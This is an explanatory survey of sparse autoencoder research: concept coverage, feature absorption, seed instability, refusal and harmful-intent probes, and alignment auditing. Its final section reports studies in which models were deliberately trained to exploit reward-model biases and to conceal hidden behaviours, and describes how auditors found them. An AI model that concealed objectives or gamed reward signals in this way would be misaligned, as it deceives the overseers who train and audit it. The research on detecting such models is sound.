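*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* provides the best evidence that the failures aren't inevitable. In this post, a researcher had Anthropic's model Claude try to improve dictionaries on SynthSAEBench. Overnight, Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, the score reached 0.97, about the same as that of the linear probes. One of the improvements was a new encoder based on an algorithm from a 2010 paper.

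These gains may not carry over to language models. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the researcher suspected that many of the high scores came from tuning too closely to one artificial model, and planned to test the method on others with different properties. Korznikov and colleagues had already found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK dictionaries were about as competitive with the fully trained version as the other types had been.

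SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a minimum test. The benchmark's features are linear directions, as dictionaries assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other ways, which is uncertain because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap. The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen on language models, such as Matryoshka dictionaries learning good latents despite poor reconstruction. The paper also acknowledges that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

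## Concepts missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

Nobody has a full list of the features in a commercial language model, so researchers can't count missing concepts as they can with artificial data. But they can test which concepts the model can describe and then search a dictionary for features that represent them. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024.

The three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, decompose activations from the model's middle layer. Each leaves up to 35% of the variance in those activations unexplained.

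### The London boroughs

Claude could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary seemed to have latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, which would leave about 13 without one.

To search for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short text that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would narrowly qualify if its description said "especially Richard Feynman", but not if it mentioned Feynman only as an example.

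This test could miss some latents that exist. A borough's latent might be the sixth most active, or Claude might describe it too vaguely. The model might also store some boroughs mainly in other layers, which these dictionaries do not cover. Linear probes on the middle layer would help settle this.

The reconstruction can still include a concept that has no latent of its own if other latents represent it in combination. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Someone searching the dictionary for a single New York City latent would still not find one.

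### How common a concept has to be

Whether a concept has a latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in similar text. (The count is rough, since the metal lead, for example, has the same spelling as a common verb.)

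Common concepts almost always had latents and rare ones usually didn't, though larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
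| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

If an element's name appears once in 5 million tokens, it is about five times too rare for the smallest dictionary and about half as frequent as the middle one requires, so both probably lack a latent for the element. The name is more than twice as frequent as the largest dictionary requires, so that dictionary probably has one.

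The relation also gives a rough estimate of how much dead latents reduce the dictionary's coverage of rare concepts. If all 33.6 million latents in the largest dictionary were live, and the revived ones were as useful as the existing live ones, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 34 million tokens. A concept that appears once in 20 million tokens would then probably have a latent, though in the actual dictionary it probably doesn't.

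Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times the number of live latents in their largest dictionary. If 65% of the latents still died, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total.

The computation needed for training would grow even faster. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so 85 times as many latents would take about 7,200 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude short of covering every feature. They expect that finding all the features with this method would take far more computation than training Claude did.

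"Scaling Monosemanticity" tentatively suggests that Zipf's law may explain the relation between a dictionary's size and the rarity of the concepts it covers. Under Zipf's law, the millionth most common concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, so a dictionary that covers the million most common concepts reaches concepts ten times rarer than one that covers only the hundred thousand most common.

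The relation doesn't show whether a gap comes from the dictionary or from Claude. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Claude may represent some of the rarest elements poorly or not at all. The boroughs are better evidence of a failure of the dictionary, because Claude had clearly learned about them.

### Merged and split concepts

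A concept can also lack its own latent because the dictionary merges it with related concepts. The smallest Claude dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. The middle dictionary has two more specific latents in its place, and the largest has eleven. Someone who searched the smallest dictionary for one of those narrower concepts would find only the general latent.

Merging doesn't explain every difference between the dictionaries. The two larger ones contain a group of latents about earthquakes, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest one.

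Splitting can cause the opposite problem, where a dictionary has latents for several narrow concepts but none for the broad one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A simple classifier that uses both latents is much better at detecting tokens that start with the letter in either case than a classifier that uses only one. This kind of gap is fairly easy to repair once someone has found all the narrow latents.

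### Absorbed by a more specific latent

Feature absorption occurs when a narrower latent fires in place of a broad one on some inputs. It is harder to notice because the broad latent still fires on most of the inputs it should.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent in one Gemma Scope dictionary that seems to detect tokens starting with "S". It activates on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another latent activates on "short" and its variants, and its decoder direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's. This second latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

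To check that the model relied on this component, they switched off the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. It fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching the latent off had almost no effect.

Training favors absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1, so the activations for "short" are (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per feature activates both at 1, for a total activation of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is proportional to the total activation, so it falls by 29% on this input. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k active latents.

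To isolate the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained a small dictionary with four latents on artificial data containing four features at right angles. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all of them. They then made one feature appear only with a more common one. The common feature's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent combined both features' directions.

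In this experiment, the common feature is active on 25% of inputs and the rarer one on 5%. With one latent per feature, the average total activation of the two latents is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 per input. With absorption, it is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, about 10% less, and the reconstruction is equally good. Absorption therefore lowers the training loss, so better optimisation of the same loss would not remove it.

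Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A wider dictionary covers rarer concepts, but its latents for broad concepts may have more exceptions.

The measure probably undercounts absorption. It counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates weakly.

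### What changes with the random seed

Retraining a dictionary from different random weights changes which concepts are missing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other dictionary.

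By this standard, two dictionaries with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another dictionary responded to fragments of words. Any single dictionary therefore probably lacks some interpretable latents that another training run would produce. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss.

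In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 to see how often each latent reappears. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Agreement appears higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

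The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Because the unstable latents were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing them still affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

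Together, the unstable latents from one run span nearly the same directions as those from another, so they aren't just noise. A likely explanation is that the runs divide up the same region differently, much as one can draw many different pairs of axes on the same plane.

To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds consistently recovered the ordinary features. They also recovered the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it, and a typical latent there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In such cases, a search for a particular concept might succeed in one dictionary and fail in another, even though both capture the region it belongs to.

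Other gaps should depend much less on the seed. A concept far below the frequency threshold is rare in every run on the same data. The three Claude dictionaries also followed nearly the same curve once Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of live latents. Near the threshold, about half of the concepts have latents, and which ones do may depend on chance. Absorption should also recur with every seed because it lowers the loss, although the affected words might change.

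It's unclear how many of the 13 boroughs would gain a latent with another seed. Larger dictionaries agreed less in Paulo and Belrose's tests, which suggests that the Claude dictionaries could vary a lot between seeds. But the Claude dictionaries used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and both studies found this type more stable than TopK. Repeating the borough test on several seeds would show how many boroughs gain a latent.

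Pooling latents from several runs could increase coverage, depending on which latents researchers keep. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often, and after brief training these explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. This method makes a dictionary more reproducible but discards latents that appeared in only one run, including any for concepts missing from the other runs.

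### More training data

Longer training reduces the differences between seeds but doesn't eliminate them. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B.

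| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents that match the reference | ReLU latents that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. Even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary's latents have stopped changing.

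The match rates might be lower for fully independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

More data did not reliably reduce absorption either. Dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference. This fits the calculation above, because extra data does not change the incentive to absorb features.

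### The error that larger dictionaries leave

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that as dictionaries grew, their reconstruction error was best described by a power law plus a constant. The power-law part shrinks towards zero with more latents, but the constant part remains. This suggests that missing rare concepts are not the only source of error, because if they were, a large enough dictionary should reconstruct the activations almost perfectly.

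The paper divides the unexplained variance of dictionaries for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into three parts. One comes from features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. Another is error that a linear function of the activations can predict, and the paper calls the rest nonlinear error.

The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear error, since new dictionaries are harder to train on it. It still makes the model's predictions worse, in proportion to the size of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reduced it somewhat by using dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the network.

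Some of the unexplained variance in Claude's activations may reflect structure that a dictionary of this kind can't represent well at any size, so not all of it should be attributed to missing concepts. Unexplained variance can also be low even when rare concepts are missing, because the absence of a rare concept barely affects the total.

### Dictionaries for rare concepts

If the rare concepts we want to find belong to a known subject, training a dictionary on that subject may take less compute than training one with billions of latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a general dictionary and a small set of example texts. They retrieve similar texts from a large collection and continue training the dictionary on them. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text may be much more common in the retrieved texts.

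They used about 9,200 tokens of physics examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. They measured coverage by listing the ten tokens that each latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. The specialised dictionary's lists included clearly more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from a dictionary with extra training on general text. This is only indirect evidence about concepts, since a latent can promote a word without detecting the corresponding concept.

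Muhamed and colleagues also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while theirs minimises

(1/t) log(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one input and t sets how strongly the worst inputs dominate. Suppose three inputs have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. In ordinary training, each input gets a quarter of the weight in the gradient. With t = 1, the fourth gets about 95%. In a test on simple children's stories, a very large t lowered the error on rare tokens, at the cost of a slightly higher average error.

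One test of the practical value of specialised dictionaries used a classifier that told professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. Switching off gender-related latents from a general dictionary raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%. Using a specialised dictionary instead raised it to 88.5%.

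Retraining the classifier after switching off the latents removed most of that advantage, giving accuracies of 89.0% with the general dictionary and 89.5% with the specialised one. The specialised dictionary helped much more when the general one had obvious gaps. When the general dictionary was cut to an eighth of its size, accuracy after retraining was only 57.1%, but specialised training of the smaller dictionary raised it to 88.5%.

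Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good examples. It could probably find latents for the missing London boroughs, because anyone can list their names and retrieve texts about them. It helps much less in an audit for concepts nobody has thought to look for.

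## Detecting refusal and harmful intent with a dictionary

Safety researchers want dictionaries to show whether a model recognises a request as harmful or is about to refuse it, so missing latents for these concepts would matter more than missing latents for a few London boroughs. Harmfulness and refusal are also easier to test than most concepts, because researchers can collect examples of harmful and harmless requests and compare the dictionary with simpler tools.

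### The refusal direction

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on building a bomb. Earlier work had linked this behaviour to a single direction in a model's activations, called the refusal direction. Researchers find it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how well dictionaries capture this direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the model's middle layer, one using 400 million tokens of general web text and the other using the same number of tokens from chatbot conversations.

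To get a dictionary's version of the refusal direction, they subtracted its average reconstructions in the same way. The constant b_pre cancels, which leaves

r̂ = Σⱼ (Hⱼ − Sⱼ)dⱼ

where Hⱼ and Sⱼ are the average activations of latent j on harmful and harmless instructions, and dⱼ is its decoder direction. A latent that responds equally to both kinds of instruction contributes nothing. Ideally, a few latents with clear meanings would supply most of the sum.

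Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of Hⱼ − Sⱼ and measured how well the top few could approximate the original direction. A single latent from the chat dictionary approximated it at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text dictionary. The chat latent activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top web-text latent often activated at the end of the assistant's answers, and the next one activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

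The web-text dictionary did have a latent that seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the words "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than mentions of harm, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a latent for them. This fits the link Templeton and colleagues found between how often a concept appears in the training data and whether a dictionary has a latent for it.

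The problem barely showed in general measures of quality. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%.

The dictionary's training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. A dictionary trained on chat data with activations from the base model (the version before chat training) captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with activations from the chat model.

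These results come from one small model and one dictionary per combination of text and model. Paulo and Belrose found large differences between random seeds, so chance could account for some of the gap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so a dictionary that captures one badly might capture another well.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

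In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They counted a prompt as harmful even if it included a successful jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some prompts also contained jailbreaks, and others included harmful text but asked only for something harmless, such as its word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

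Smith and colleagues expected dictionaries to do well on these unfamiliar prompts because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental differences between datasets than one that uses all the raw activations.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

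Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. To find out whether the dictionary was losing information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did than the probe on raw activations.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
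| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions kept enough information to separate familiar prompts, but lost some of the information needed to separate new ones. Testing only on prompts similar to the training data would have revealed almost none of this loss.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even an ideal dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them imprecisely. Finally, it may represent misleading cues as cleanly as the real signal, so a probe with few latents could just as easily rely on those cues.

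The drop in the reconstruction test suggests that the dictionary is missing something. Rarity in the training text doesn't seem to fully explain this. Smith and colleagues added the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's chat data and also tried resetting some of its latents first. Neither change made a clear difference, although their measurements were noisy and the extra training was short.

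A commenter on the post proposed a more favourable explanation, that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A latent for the model's concept would then score worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels, even though the latent described the model better. This could explain a small gap in scores, but not why the reconstructions lost information that the raw activations contained.

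### Why a linear probe can succeed

A linear probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two labelled groups. A dictionary can omit that direction if the direction accounts for little of the variance.

Suppose harmful intent shifts the activations by 0.2 along one direction. Other influences vary the activations along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the variance in all other directions adds up to 1. If the variation is normally distributed, a probe with its threshold halfway between the two group means, two standard deviations from each, misclassifies only about 2.3% of prompts.

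The shift accounts for about 1% of the total variance if half of all prompts are harmful, but only about four millionths if one in 10,000 is. In the second case, a dictionary could omit the shift with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty makes omission even more likely. With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier example of a dying latent, the best activation is zero for any contribution below 0.25.

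Rarity doesn't affect the probe in the same way, because a researcher can collect harmful prompts and give them as much weight as harmless ones. But the researcher has to know which prompts are harmful, because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions split prompts into two groups, and only the labels indicate which split matters.

A small number of labels can be enough. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that 100 examples each of harmful and benign prompts were enough in 12 models. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonest answers with as few as one to ten positive examples.

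With so few positives, adding hundreds of negative examples raised the average AUC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is useful for safety because examples of normal behaviour are easy to collect. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

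However, spam is a simple concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that their results may not extend to new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. Someone also has to find the first few examples of the misbehaviour.

Probes can look better than they are if the test data resembles the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples from the same datasets, gave an AUC of 0.996. When whole datasets were held out, the AUC fell to 0.912. A probe on dictionary latents did worse, at 0.838.

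False alarms are another problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Google DeepMind's near-perfect scores may therefore depend partly on its choice of prompts.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model has a single feature for the concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found two directions nearly at right angles in the same layer, one using activations from the last token and the other using the maximum over all tokens. Removing the last-token direction left the other almost intact. A dictionary may therefore lack a single latent for harmful intent because the model has no single feature for it.

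### Latents that miss true instances

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still be an unreliable detector of it. Researchers usually work out what a latent means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This method doesn't show them the texts that should have activated it but didn't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for these misses. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it.

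The test was applied to a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts hadn't caused these failures, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. The judges rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable", close to the 83% for real activating texts.

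Only about 6% of these interpretable latents had such low sensitivity, but the test covered only fairly common latents. To be included, a latent needed at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, and shortened versions of those texts had to activate it too. These conditions excluded 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries and would probably have excluded a latent for a rare kind of harmful request.

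Larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. The decline also appeared in smaller tests of seven types of dictionary, including Matryoshka. Feature absorption is one likely cause.

TopK dictionaries can also miss a concept because they keep only the k highest readings. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest readings are 5, 4, 1.02 and 1.00. The latent at 1.02 is active. If a rewording lowers its reading to 0.99 and changes nothing else, the latent at 1.00 takes its place, although the evidence for the first latent's concept has barely changed.

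Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK dictionaries of three sizes on GPT-2, with three values of k, then compared which latents were active on the original and paraphrased texts. The table shows averages across dictionary sizes for rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Active latents allowed (k) | Share of rare latents that stay active | Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff |
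|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference once k was fixed. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have led to the least reliable setting. At k = 128, paraphrasing switched off 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff but fewer than 1% of those furthest from it.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity instead rose as more latents were active. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Tian and colleagues checked whether a latent activated on a new text, which is more likely when k is higher. Huang and colleagues looked only at latents already active on the original text. Raising k adds weakly active latents to this group, so the average can fall even if the strongly active ones remain just as reliable.

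Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations into a single vector, although their dictionaries were trained on individual tokens, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

One proposal adds a loss term that keeps latents that are active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5% and barely worsened reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, and Gemma 2 9B showed none.

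### The symmetry-matching repair

A dictionary's latents should stay mostly unchanged when a text is paraphrased, but not when its meaning changes. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, Balogh (2026) trains dictionaries to respond more evenly to important changes, such as adding "not" to a sentence or replacing one drug name with another.

The name comes from the theory of error-detecting codes, where an edit that leaves the encoded result unchanged is called a symmetry of the encoding. For example, if swapping two digits of an identification number leaves its check digit valid, the swap is a symmetry and the check cannot catch the mistake. Balogh's condition is that no important change should be a symmetry of the dictionary.

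For each pair of sentences, let z and z′ be the latent activations before and after the change. The response is the distance between them relative to the size of z:

D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

The method groups pairs by type of change and adds a penalty for uneven responses within a group. The penalty is the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| / (2K²D̄)

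K is the number of pairs and D̄ is their average response. Responses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give V = 1/3. Three equal responses give V = 0, even if all three are tiny, so a low V doesn't show that the dictionary detects the changes. Balogh measures the weakest fifth of responses separately.

Balogh trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The penalty raised the average of the weakest responses in all 16 groups of changes and all three models, and barely affected the reconstruction of ordinary web text. It also raised the average for kinds of change not included in training.

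The evidence that this makes information easier to use is much weaker. The best result comes from a test of negation on Qwen. A probe on the model's own activations had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the standard dictionary and 0.91 for one on the dictionary with the new penalty. The penalty recovered about 40% of the AUC lost with the standard dictionary.

Other tests showed no benefit or some harm. The improvement on negation in real radiology reports was too small to distinguish from zero. Probes for dose values got worse on all three models. When Balogh trained a Qwen dictionary on negation alone, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.81. Balogh argues that the method helps only where the standard dictionary has room for improvement.

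Larger relative responses can also be misleading. On Qwen's weakest radiology pairs for negation, the relative response rose although the latents moved slightly less in absolute terms. This can happen if z shrinks, because D divides by the size of z.

The results are promising for known types of change, but they don't yet show that the method produces better detectors in general. Balogh also did not test it on refusal or harmful intent. Like probes and feature anchoring, the method requires someone to specify in advance what matters.

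### The case for dictionaries

The poor results for harmful intent match a broader comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested dictionary probes on 113 tasks. They sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger method to compare against.

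Some of the disadvantage comes from using one latent at a time. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that predicts protein structures. For one type of structure, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.51 and a supervised probe had 0.82. In the main part of the model, a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the F1 of a probe on raw activations, so the dictionary kept most of the information but spread it over many latents.

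Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when there are no labels. On the same protein model, a companion study found latents for functional patterns that were missing from a standard protein database, so nobody could have used that database's labels to train a probe for them. This advantage could also matter in open-ended audits of language models.

Smith and colleagues also found their dictionary useful for checking data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and corrected the difference before training the final probes. The dictionary therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent score, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods can expose similar problems.

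Fomin used latents for the same purpose and found that 28% to 44% of the most influential ones depended on which datasets were in the training data. Those latents were poor detectors of attacks but helped explain why the probes did worse on new datasets.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that dictionaries may be most useful when people know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, the labels in the earlier classifier of professors and nurses could not separate gender from profession, but a researcher could read the texts that activate each latent and switch off the ones related to gender. Marks acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting tokens also works well on this task, so the example is weaker evidence that dictionaries will help with harder tasks.

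## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for unwanted goals or behaviours without knowing what they will find. To test auditing methods, researchers can give a model a secret goal and ask others to discover it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025.

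### The planted objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained to secretly seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. It was first trained on invented documents about a fake Oxford University study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

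Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders as the tools auditors use in such audits.

Because the teams had so many sources of clues, their success doesn't show how much the dictionary helped. Later work replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can repeat the same audit with different tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents failed with a dictionary trained without those documents.

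A successful audit like this shows that the dictionary had the concept the auditors needed, but it doesn't measure how often a dictionary would lack the concept behind some other objective.

### A latent for chocolate but none for the objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model again with a new dictionary, trained only on general data. The dictionary had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. Giving agents this dictionary did not reliably improve their success rate, whatever other tools they had.

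Agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the audited model. One copy describes an activation vector in words, and the other reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, some descriptions referred to this as a known bias of reward models. Agents with this tool could identify the objective without access to the model's training data.

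The model therefore seems to have encoded a concept that the dictionary missed. This is somewhat uncertain because the copy that wrote the descriptions had also learned about the fake study and might have drawn on that knowledge. These tools also produce false details. But earlier work found a feature for reward-model bias in the same layer, just before the middle of the network.

The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions of activations from two thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A dictionary of any size trained on that layer might have missed the central concept.

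Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, often found them almost immediately with a simple text search for "reward model". Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they mostly searched that later data.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

One planted objective can't show how useful dictionaries are in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

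An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Dictionaries helped little on any type of model.

Dictionaries did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better, with up to 15 successes.

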